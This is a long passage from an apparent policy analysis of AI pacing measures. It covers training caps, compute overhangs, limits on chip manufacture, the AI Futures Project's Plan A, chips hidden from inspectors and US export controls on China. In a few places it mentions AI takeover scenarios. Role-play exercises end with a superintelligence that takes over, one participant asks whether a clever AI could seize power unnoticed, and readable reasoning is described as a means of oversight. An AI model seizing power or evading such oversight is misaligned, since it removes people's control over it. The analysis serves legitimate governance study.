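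The AI Futures Project puts more weight on catch-up but draws a similar conclusion about policy. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) expect that a company released from a limit on capability, or one that broke it, could return very quickly to something close to the original trend, because it would have kept improving its algorithms and could apply them at once. They still support such a limit. They note that almost every way of slowing AI creates some kind of overhang, and that an overhang makes a policy harmful only if faster progress later does more harm than the extra time does good. Governments might also keep the limit or lift it gradually, which would prevent the jump.

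### Overhangs in other technologies

If developers usually catch up after a pause, other industries should show the same pattern. In a study for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger looked for technologies whose progress had stopped or slowed for some outside reason and later resumed, and checked whether they then grew faster than before. Heninger excluded cases in which a new technology took over from one that had levelled off, because these can look like a pause and catch-up growth on a chart but have a different cause.

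Heninger concluded that overhangs are uncommon. The land speed record partly caught up, but the faster growth didn't last, and few people had ever put much effort into breaking it.

A reader proposed the naval treaties between the world wars as a more important case. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, and the treaty system ended in 1936. By the reader's count, the United States entered the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and one small escort carrier. The reader counted each escort carrier as 0.3 of a large one and found that the fleet grew 8.4-fold by 1945, from 7.3 to 61.2. Aircraft had kept improving while the treaties restricted ships, so each new carrier was also far more effective than an old one. The reader saw a parallel with AI chips, which would improve while a cap restricted training.

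Heninger then examined figures for the total tonnage of several navies, which seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A writer on naval history persuaded Heninger that the figures were unusable because they mixed warships with support vessels and active ships with reserves, and in places seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. The writer also argued that America built so many carriers because it was at war, and that without the war it would have had no more than 30 large carriers in 1945, with or without the treaties. The growth is therefore better evidence about wartime spending than about catching up. It may still be relevant to a cap that collapses because of a conflict, when governments would be willing to spend on a similar scale.

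Another reader objected that AI differs from most of Heninger's cases. Progress in many technologies depends on research into the technology itself, so nothing accumulates when that research stops. AI may depend mainly on compute, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone trains larger models. This objection is convincing for hardware but less convincing for the skills needed to use it. The study is also weak evidence against catch-up because so few technologies have ever paused and restarted.

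AI's history may include a closer case. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that there was a hardware overhang in the early 2010s. If so, researchers took several years to use it up. But they were still learning that larger models were worth the money, which developers coming out of a cap would already know.

### A national crash programme

A government acting urgently could move faster than any company. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated how much training compute the United States could assemble by the end of 2027 if it pooled private companies' chips and spent as large a share of GDP as it did on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak and the Apollo programme 0.8 percent. The same shares of GDP in 2025 would be about $122 billion and $244 billion a year.

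Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers to get 27 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's expected stock at the end of 2027. They estimated that a 100-day run using 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute and 500 times that of the largest run when they wrote. With 16-bit arithmetic and 35 percent utilisation, the same chips would perform about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 18 times what Colossus 2 can do in that time.

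Berg and Ho estimated that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the government could use emergency powers to give the project priority on the 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired plants planned for 2027. Their estimate depends on power use falling in proportion to utilisation, which is optimistic because chips draw a lot of power even while they wait for data. At Dean's 550 watts per H100-equivalent, the project would need about 15 gigawatts, more than the planned gas plants could supply.

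A 500-fold increase in two and a half years, or about 12-fold a year, is a reasonable upper bound on how fast training compute could grow while a country is still buying the chips. After a long cap, the chips would already be in place, and a government could begin by pooling them. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. They also list reasons why even a well-funded project might be slower. Developers need trial runs at intermediate sizes before they commit to a very large one, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and required much more work than expected. A war over Taiwan, which might be the reason for the project, could also cut off the supply of chips.

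### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic provided a small example of a pause in November 2026, when it postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he wrote that AI companies should slow down, though not stop. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he explains that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

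In the AI Futures Project's model, by contrast, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic postponed one pretraining run but did not stop its research. Its staff can still run experiments, improve algorithms and train existing models further, so the January run will start with better methods than a November run would have had.

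By a rough calculation, separate from AI Futures' model, a training run that starts six weeks late can make up all but about a week and a half of the delay. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, they improve by 13 percent in six weeks. If the company's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, it increases by 11 percent in that time. A run that uses both gains has 26 percent more effective compute than one that started six weeks earlier. At the recent rate of 15-fold a year, the effective compute of the largest runs grows by 37 percent in six weeks. Measured in orders of magnitude, the 26 percent gain is about three quarters of that growth.

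Measures that restrict research have larger effects in the same model. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

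Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because they measure different things. A company can lose sales and standing from a six-week product delay that hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. The two-to-three-day estimate suggests that briefly stopping large runs achieves little if research continues. A three-year cap could achieve more, because a company would miss several generations of models and whatever it would have learned from them, whereas in six weeks it misses at most part of one run. The estimate also comes from a model that assumes research carries over into the next run, so it isn't evidence that developers catch up.

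### Signs to watch for

The next Claude models will offer weak evidence of whether Anthropic has caught up. It has if the model it starts training in January is as capable on release as the earlier trend predicts for that date. If that model and the ones after it all arrive about six weeks behind the trend, Anthropic has only resumed its earlier pace without making up the lost time. Release dates vary by more than six weeks for other reasons, so one model won't be enough to tell.

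Training runs much larger than a developer's previous ones are more informative, and companies can study them before any cap exists. Developers usually predict a large model's performance from a series of smaller ones. If those predictions hold across a tenfold or thirtyfold jump, and the run needs few restarts, intermediate runs matter less and fast catch-up is more likely. Repeated failures, or a model that is clearly worse than predicted, would suggest slower growth. Companies rarely publish this information, so regulators would have to require them to disclose it.

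During a cap, inspectors could look for signs that a developer is preparing to use more compute quickly when it ends. A developer that expects to catch up would connect its sites, practice using full clusters in training runs just under the limit, store training data it can't yet use, and sign customer contracts that let it take back chips at short notice. Companies that let their large-cluster teams go and commit most of their chips to customers for years will need longer to restart.

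Regulators could tell which model fits within about a year of the cap ending, from the size of the first new runs. In the three-year example, a largest run of around 3.5 times the cap at the end of 2030 would fit the resume model, and one of 40 times or more would fit full catch-up. Regulators could know sooner if developers had to report large runs before starting them. A 100-day run at 43 times the cap would take more than half of the chips that could support the largest feasible run, so the developer would have to move many chips away from other work, which would be visible in its data centres before training began.

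## Limiting chip manufacture as well as training

Governments could shrink the jump that follows a training cap by also limiting the supply of chips. Proposals range from a ban on new data centres to the removal of AI chips and the factories that make them.

### Proposals, from the mildest to the strongest

In December 2025, US Senator Bernie Sanders became probably the first member of Congress to endorse a national moratorium on building data centres (Amelia Davidson, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*, 2025). Such a moratorium would limit where chips can run, but not how many the factories make. Owners could install the chips in other countries or store them until the moratorium ended. Since a large data centre takes about two years to build, developers would take longer to use up the overhang, but the moratorium would not shrink it much.

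Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, opposed the moratorium and argued that slowing AI now misses the real risk, as Asianet Newsable's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI* (2025) reports. He had already proposed an alternative in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). If liability laws proved too weak, governments would be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Makers of industrial AI hardware would add a component that lets a chip run only if it receives three signatures each week from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could exempt a favoured company or an army. Consumer hardware would need no signatures.

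This "soft pause" limits the use of chips but not their manufacture, so all the chips would restart together when the three bodies signed again. It would also take years to become effective because the chips already in use lack the component. If every chip installed from January 2027 had it and the 43 million H100-equivalents already operating did not, the new chips would make up 90 percent of the stock only when the total reached 430 million. On the central forecast of chip supply, that would happen in early 2030, or somewhat sooner if owners retired old chips. Until then, governments would have to find and switch off older chips by other means.

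The draft treaty by MIRI's researchers covers both existing and new chips. Besides capping training runs, it would require owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared site that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s can do about 5 × 10²² FLOP in 100 days, a twentieth of the draft's limit on training. Inspectors would also monitor the chip factories and track each new AI chip until it reached a declared site. The treaty would still allow chip production to continue, so the overhang could keep growing inside the monitored sites.

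In a 2023 essay on AI companies' own safety policies, alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that a world united on reducing catastrophic risk could enforce a long global pause, including a moratorium on developing and producing some types of computing hardware. Christiano was describing an ideal world and didn't specify which hardware the moratorium would cover.

The strongest proposal, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* by AI researcher David Krueger (2026), would get rid of both advanced AI chips and the factories that build them, under an international agreement that lets countries check one another. Governments would buy out the companies and pay for chips that people hand in, perhaps well above the market price. They might also have to watch the relatively few people with the expertise to start again. Buying the 43 million H100-equivalents now operating would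 cost about $650 billion at $15,000 each, roughly what Blackwell chips cost per H100-equivalent. That excludes any premium and the cost of the factories.

### Where to apply a limit

The supply chain has several narrow points, and a limit at each would take effect at a different speed and affect different people.

| Point | How soon fewer AI chips appear | Who else loses supply |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | About two years | Makers of phones, computers and ordinary memory |
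| Advanced chip factories | Months | Buyers of phone processors and CPUs |
| High-bandwidth memory | Months | Few others |
| Advanced packaging | Weeks to months | Few others |
| Delivery of finished chips | At once | Nobody else |

ASML is the easiest company to monitor, because no other firm makes EUV machines. But if governments stopped it from shipping more of them, the existing machines would keep running, and TSMC could raise its output for AI and other high-performance computing about 1.5-fold by using the capacity that now makes its other products. If each unit of silicon also kept improving by 35 percent a year, yearly output of AI computing power could be 3.6 times higher after three years without any new machines. The true figure would be lower, since some of that improvement comes from new processes that need new machines. Still, a ban on lithography sales is better suited to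 preventing growth in the 2030s than to preventing an overhang before 2030.

Krueger lists two points even further back in the supply chain: the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for EUV machines, and the mines at Spruce Pine in North Carolina. The mines supply very pure quartz, which silicon makers use for the crucibles that hold molten silicon. Closing the mines would therefore hurt makers of every kind of chip. A reader objected that Krueger's essay didn't say how phones and laptops would stay in production if the mines or TSMC closed.

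High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging are better targets for a limit meant to affect only AI chips. AI chips already use most of the world's supply of both, and ordinary phones and laptops need neither. A limit on HBM might make computers cheaper, because memory makers would have less reason to switch production lines from ordinary memory to HBM. Over several years, however, chip designers would look for ways around the limit. Cerebras already sells AI chips that use memory on the processor instead of HBM.

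A limit on deliveries is the quickest to start, because chip designers already know who their customers are and governments already license some exports. On its own, it has the same weakness as a moratorium on data centres. If TSMC and Nvidia kept producing, finished chips would pile up in warehouses, and a government that ended the limit could release them within weeks. It would probably be most practical to combine a quota on deliveries, which inspectors can count, with a matching limit on HBM or packaging so that no stockpile forms. The quota would have to be set in H100-equivalents, since newer chips are each more powerful.

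### Quotas, freezes, halts and removal

The table compares limits that start at the end of 2026. The last column assumes that one training run can use 3.5 percent of the world's chips, the share that a run on all of Colossus 2 would use.

| Limit | H100-equivalents added, 2027–2029 | Stock at end of 2029 | Largest 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (central forecast) | 332 million | 375 million | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
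| Quota: stock grows 0.2 OOM a year | 128 million | 171 million | 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Output frozen at its December 2026 rate | 124 million | 167 million | 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Production halted | 12 million | 55 million | 5.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Production halted, 90 percent of chips removed | None | 5.5 million | 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The quota allows the stock of chips, rather than sales, to grow by 58 percent (0.2 OOM) a year. Owners could add 25 million H100-equivalents in 2027, slightly fewer than they installed in 2026 and about 40 percent below the rate they should reach by December, so chipmakers would have to cut output sharply and then expand again. A freeze leads to nearly the same stock after three years without that initial cut, but more of the chips arrive early, when a new agreement may be most likely to fail. If the training cap also rose by 0.2 OOM a year, the quota would keep the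 overhang at its original size.

Only removing existing chips would reduce the overhang quickly. If the training cap is set at Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, governments would have to remove about 90 percent of the world's chips to bring the largest feasible run down to the cap. With MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they could leave fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. No plausible removal programme would achieve that, so a cap this low needs on-site inspectors whatever happens to chip production.

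People who use AI models would notice any of these limits, because demand for inference already exceeds supply. Under the quota or the freeze, capacity would keep growing, though more slowly than customers want, and prices would probably rise. After a halt, developers could move chips from research to serving customers. OpenAI could roughly double its capacity for customers this way, but only once, and further gains would have to come from software. Removing 90 percent of the chips would end most current use of AI, unless developers switched customers to much smaller models.

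A limit on AI chips alone would benefit buyers of other chips, since factories would have wafers and memory to spare. Views differ on what consumers would lose if the factories themselves were removed. Krueger thinks they would mainly give up AI, because phones and laptops have improved little in the past decade. One author of the AI Futures Project's proposal, described below, instead imagined a world that had "learned to live without computers" in a LessWrong discussion of the proposal. The outcome depends on which factories close, because older production lines could still make slower phone and laptop processors if governments left them open.

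### Plan A: more chips, in places where a rival can destroy them

The most detailed recent plan does the opposite of limiting chip production. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommends Plan A, under which superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives in 2040. *AI 2040* estimates that it would otherwise arrive in 2030. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI down together, and because neither trusts the other, each must be able to check everything that matters.

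In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026), who contributed to the project, describes three steps. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move both these and the new chips into licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Alexander argues that joint control would be fairly easy because few companies design AI chips, few factories make them, and all of these are in the United States, China or countries under their influence. The governments would tell these companies and factories to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check that they do. Monitoring equipment for the data centres would take another one to two years to develop.

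According to hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, the agreement starts by stopping all new training runs, which governments would probably enforce by checking that data centres do only inference. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that this stop lasts about six months in 2029. Training then resumes at a controlled pace, and the companies must publish their research. They can study new algorithms, but the countries in the agreement decide which ones are too dangerous to use. Most further progress is supposed to come from more compute.

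Tom Davidson's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (Forethought) quotes Plan A's figures for growth in the stock of compute, which are about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year from 2030 to 2033 and 0.1 to 0.3 OOM a year from 2034 to 2040. That makes the stock roughly 100 times larger by 2033 and 10,000 times larger by 2040. The early rate is fivefold growth a year, twice the recent growth rate of chip sales.

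Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours several reasons for preferring this. Governments can destroy a data centre, but they can't make researchers forget an algorithm. Running more copies of a familiar kind of AI, or a larger version of it, adds less risk than letting AI systems invent new kinds. Spare compute can also be used to make AI safer. If an AI that reasons in readable text needs ten times as much compute as one that doesn't, a world whose compute grows tenfold in a year or two will have enough to use the readable one. People also get the economic benefits of AI in the meantime.

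Kokotajlo accepts that the extra chips would be dangerous if the agreement collapsed. A company that was a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month away in 2033. Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction". New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Each country would also build its new data centres abroad, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other could seize them without attacking the owner's territory. If the agreement failed, both sides would lose the new chips and return to roughly the stock they had before it.

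Forethought's essay expresses doubt that governments would go through with this. It uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors) about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks with 100 times the compute and less than a day with 10,000 times. A government would have to detect the violation, decide what to do and destroy the chips within that time.

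Deciding to punish a violation may be the hardest part. A country that has suffered a nuclear attack has little left to lose by striking back, but one that punished a violation would lose its own data centres and much of its economy in return. It would also have to destroy the rival's chip factories and robots, or the rival could soon rebuild. Davidson points out that Nvidia persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger lobbying against destroying most of the physical economy.

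Kokotajlo answers that destroying chips should be costly, so that governments don't do it over a trade dispute. They would still do it if they were frightened enough, and if they weren't, the danger would probably be smaller. This reasoning holds only if governments judge the danger correctly, and Kokotajlo says Plan A is most likely to fail by regulators approving something unsafe.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. As Davidson notes, someone who thinks an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is 99 percent likely to kill everyone loses little by making it 100 times faster. But for someone who expects a shortage of compute to prevent the explosion, and puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent, Plan A's chips could create the danger the plan is meant to avoid.

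### The chips that inspectors don't find

Every proposal that covers existing chips must allow for some that stay hidden. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in huge data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and investigators could trace many others through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

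Smuggling figures suggest that the estimate is a little optimistic. According to Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling*, smugglers had taken about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was 3.3 percent of the 20 million sold by then, more than twice the share that the plan expects to stay hidden. But it may still be possible to find smuggled chips. Many may be in ordinary commercial data centres, which China could declare. The estimate's accuracy depends on whether a government that wanted to cheat could leave those chips out of its declaration without being caught.

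Even 1.5 percent of the stock at the end of 2026 is about 650,000 H100-equivalents. If one government gathered them in one place, it could do a training run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, four times Grok 4's training compute. On the central forecast, 1.5 percent of the stock at the end of 2028 would be 3 million H100-equivalents, twice the capacity of Colossus 2. This supports Krueger's warning that removing chips becomes less effective the longer governments wait.

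A secret project with hidden chips can keep improving its algorithms, so the open projects have limited time to make AI safe. Alexander says the AI Futures Project expects a secret project to need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of the plan's modellers estimates that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the agreement. The modeller gives it about a 10 percent chance of reaching AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040 without being detected. The chance that the agreement itself collapses or badly weakens by then is about 50 percent.

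The gap would last ten years only if the secret project's algorithms became no more than about 1.4 times as efficient each year. If they became three times as efficient each year, the project would make up a factor of 30 in just over three years. Slower progress is plausible because a project with few chips can't run many experiments, but it could also copy whatever the open projects publish. Chip failures would help the inspectors, because a secret project would have trouble replacing its chips. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion thought most GPUs fail after about five years.

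Kokotajlo argues more generally that anyone who believes a secret project with 1 percent of the world's chips could reach superintelligence in two years should also believe that the leading companies, with far more chips, could do it in months. On that view, the hidden chips are a reason to worry about having no agreement at all. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that Plan A handles hidden chips better than an agreement that also stops production.

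Ordinary devices could eventually add to the problem. Buterin expects a laptop to match what a supercomputer could do about five years earlier, which would make any hardware limit temporary. The danger is remote for now. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an AI Futures Project estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, linked together. No government could organise that in secret, though a large increase in consumer hardware might make it possible.

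### Restricting chips and letting research continue

A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement describes a variant, "Plan A*", that reverses Plan A's main choice. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of compute instead of building many more data centres. They would let algorithmic research continue, expecting the shortage of compute to slow it. The participant thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another participant ranked it among about five plans competitive with Plan A.

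The comment gives no calculation for its estimate, but a rough one shows how much algorithmic progress would have to slow. Suppose dangerous AI would arrive in three years on the current path. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the largest training runs would by then use about 3,400 times as much effective compute as today's. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms still improved threefold a year, developers would reach that level in a little over seven years. For it to take 15 years, the yearly gain from algorithms would have to fall to about 1.7-fold, and for 30 years, to about 1.3-fold. Without a separate training cap, developers could also enlarge their runs about 20-fold by using a fifth of the world's existing chips. The yearly gain would then have to fall to about 1.4-fold for 15 years or 1.2-fold for 30.

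Such a slowdown is plausible if researchers need ever more compute for experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies. It is much less likely if AI systems take over the research and find good methods with small experiments. So 15 years is possible but optimistic, and 30 would require an almost complete stall.

The strongest argument for the variant is that if it failed, developers would first have to build the chips, which takes years. Under Plan A, the chips already exist and would remain unless someone deliberately destroyed them. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a version of Plan A that banned new data centres and allowed more algorithmic progress was "a very reasonable alternative", and that he would be very happy with it.

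Forethought's essay leans towards starting with a ban on building data centres and chip factories, because that choice is easier to reverse. If models with unfamiliar designs turn out to be hard to control, governments can allow more chips and resume scaling up the familiar designs. If governments start by allowing more chips and then find that they can't reliably detect cheating, they would have to destroy factories and data centres worth trillions of dollars.

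Letting research continue would shorten the time limit that hidden chips impose, because a secret project can steal or read about a legal project's methods, even though it can't copy its data centre. Davidson suggests better security, and favouring methods that work only at large scale or only on the legal projects' own hardware. These measures would help, but they would also make the legal projects' progress depend more on the compute that the variant restricts.

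Limits on chips are easier to enforce than limits on algorithms. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion imagined a case in which an Indian company publishes a vague paper on a new training method, others copy it before anyone is sure that it matters, and two months later an overworked agency asks the president to intervene. The participant doubted that regulating algorithms could slow progress more than twofold, and trusted governments much more to control chips, factories and EUV machines, which are physical objects.

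The same participant would destroy many of the existing chips, the factories and the EUV machines, and disperse the teams that built them. If the agreement later failed, companies would need an estimated 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train advanced AI again, and governments could use that time to negotiate a new agreement. One of the plan's authors called this plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried about a secret project with 100,000 GPUs. Such a project would matter little beside Plan A's huge data centres, but it could take the lead in AI if the rest of the world had given up its chips. In 100 days, 100,000 H100s could do 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 300 times MIRI's limit. The participant put the chance that spies would find the project at over 70 percent, and added that without robots and modern factories even a clever AI would struggle to seize power unnoticed.

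Kokotajlo's team has also tested such agreements in about ten role-playing exercises that began with an American and Chinese commitment to something like Plan A. In roughly two of them, players cut the amount of compute that companies could use for AI development, without requiring openness about the research. Researchers learned little in the next few years, a new American government lifted the limits, and companies raced to a superintelligence that took over. A handful of games is weak evidence, and the outcome reflects what the players already believed. But the players had limited only how companies used their compute, so the new government could restore it just by lifting the limits. If they had limited chip production too, the government would have had to wait for factories to make more chips.

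## Judging whether a slower chip supply would ease the race

Race dynamics are the pressures that lead a developer or state to move faster than it would choose, because it fears that a rival will get ahead. A company that wants three more months to test a model may release it anyway to avoid losing customers. A government that would otherwise accept a training cap may reject one because it can't tell whether its rival would comply. Slower chip production might ease these fears by limiting what a rival could suddenly do, but it might also make everyone compete harder for the chips that exist.

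### How fewer chips could weaken the motive to race

The argument for slower chip production assumes that a training cap is in force. Each side is more likely to respect the cap if it believes the other couldn't gain much by breaking it. When chips pile up, a violator can do a far larger training run than anyone who complies. With fewer chips, a violator can't exceed the cap by as much, so it gains less and its rivals have less reason to break the cap first. It also has to keep its chips running for longer, which gives inspectors and rivals more time to notice. Fewer developers have enough chips to compete, so governments have fewer parties to watch and persuade.

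The size of these effects depends on the limit. Suppose again that a cap holds training runs to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP until the end of 2029, and that one run can use 3.5 percent of the world's chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, rivals who stay at the cap will eventually match the violator's effective compute. The time they need is the violator's lead:

lead in years = log₁₀(violator's run ÷ cap) ÷ 0.48

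| Limit on chips from the end of 2026 | Largest 100-day run at the end of 2029 | Violator's lead | Time for a run ten times the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (central forecast) | 80 times the cap | 4.0 years | 13 days |
| Output frozen | 36 times | 3.3 years | 28 days |
| Production halted | 12 times | 2.2 years | 86 days |
| Production halted, 90 percent of chips removed | 1.2 times | 7 weeks | Over two years |

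A halt in production leaves the world with about a seventh of the chips it would otherwise have, but only cuts the violator's lead from four years to a little over two. Few governments would ignore a two-year lead, so the temptation to break the cap would be weaker but still strong. Raising the cap also reduces the temptation, because each doubling takes about seven and a half months off the lead.

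In practice, rivals would stop complying once they discovered the violation, so the violator's head start would last only until they noticed and began their own runs. Warning time may therefore matter more than the size of the jump. Without a limit on chips, a violator could finish a run ten times the cap in 13 days, perhaps before inspectors had confirmed the violation. After a halt in chip production, it would need almost three months, unless it connected several sites.

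A developer needs about 1.65 million H100-equivalents to do that run in 100 days. The world's chips at the end of 2029 could make up about 230 clusters of that size on the central forecast, or 33 after a halt. Far fewer developers would have such a cluster in either case, but the limit would prevent some developers from getting one.

### Objections and replies

Chips that already exist may be enough for a dangerous race. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with no more than 10²⁶ FLOP each, which about 33,000 H100s can supply in 100 days. The 43 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2026 could make up 1,300 clusters of that size. Halting production would therefore do little to reduce the number of developers who can compete at that scale, and better algorithms would let them do more with the same chips each year. Slower chip production can limit the number of competitors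 only if the dangerous models need very large training runs.

The policy researcher David Manheim argues that chip policy works too slowly to matter if AI advances fast. He expects policies on chip factories and power stations to matter over the next decade but not before 2028, because both take so long to build. If AI takes off before then, companies have already built or ordered the chips that will decide the outcome. If AI advances gradually, Manheim thinks the countries that use it most widely will gain the most, whoever makes the chips, because chips tend to go wherever buyers can earn the most from them.

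A reader who works on export policy replied that this leaves out the years between the two cases, roughly 2025 to 2035. In that period, a country with ten times as many chips as its rival could run ten times as many AI agents even if their models were equally good. Another reader pointed out that restrictions on chip sales can affect a country's AI models within about two years, while restrictions on chipmaking equipment take about five. Manheim then accepted that export controls on chips probably matter, but still doubted that policies on chip production do.

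Manheim's point about timing concerned where chips are made, but it also applies to making fewer of them. The table shows how long a halt at the end of 2026 would delay dangerous AI, depending on when it would otherwise arrive. The delay is how long algorithmic progress of threefold a year would take to make up for the missing chips.

| Arrival without a halt | Stock without a halt | Stock after a halt | Delay |
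|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 100 million | 55 million | 6–7 months |
| End of 2028 | 200 million | 55 million | 14 months |
| End of 2029 | 375 million | 55 million | 21 months |

Manheim is right that a limit achieves less the sooner AI arrives, though a six-month delay could still be valuable. Among milder limits, a freeze on output would delay an arrival at the end of 2027 by only about two months, and a ban on new lithography machines would hardly delay it at all.

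Limits on new chips also favour whoever already has the most. Five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, and a country far behind would have reason to refuse a freeze that kept it there. Governments could offer such a country a larger share of new chips. Suppose China has 10 percent of the existing stock, output freezes for three years, and the United States and China split all new chips evenly. China's share would rise to about 40 percent, which would make the deal attractive to China but very hard for the United States to accept. Preserving the leader's advantage might still ease the race, since a leader with a secure advantage can slow down without being overtaken, but only if it feels secure and wants to slow down.

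Scarcity could also intensify competition, as developers bid against one another for chips and look harder for efficient algorithms, which can't be withdrawn once discovered. But a shortage of chips for experiments could slow that search. Two recent cases offer some evidence of how developers and states behave when they can't get the chips they want.

### Export controls on China

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which amounted to a limit on one side of the race. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself.

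Export controls only partly limit China's access to AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. American rules also generally permit Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries.

Even so, Chinese data centres are much smaller than the largest American ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, with a forecast of 104,000 by late December. That is about 5 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, rising to about 7 percent. At 35 percent utilisation, the August capacity could do 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, half of Grok 4's training compute. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so the real figure is probably lower.

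Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger Chinese site than Horinger, located in Inner Mongolia and possibly used by TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It has 123,000 H100-equivalents and should reach 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027. It could then do more than twice Grok 4's training compute in 100 days, while Colossus 2 can already do nine times as much as Grok 4 used in the same period.

#### Chinese chip output

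Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia should make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's chips would provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's output. About a third of the chips it makes in 2026 depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in, and half use a slower kind of memory instead. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply that year, it would reach only about 11 percent.

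Chinese developers are adapting to the chips they can get. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre, but only to run models, not to train them. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and is equivalent to only about 80,000 H100s.

#### How far Chinese models trail

The gap in models is much narrower than the gap in chips. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two performed about equally well. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, adds that DeepSeek is widely thought to have benefited from OpenAI's work, perhaps by training on its models' outputs. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China as at parity with a group of countries around the G7 in AI models, but rate the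 G7 group as dominant in semiconductors. "Parity" slightly overstates China's position, since the strongest public models are American and the best Chinese ones trail by some months.

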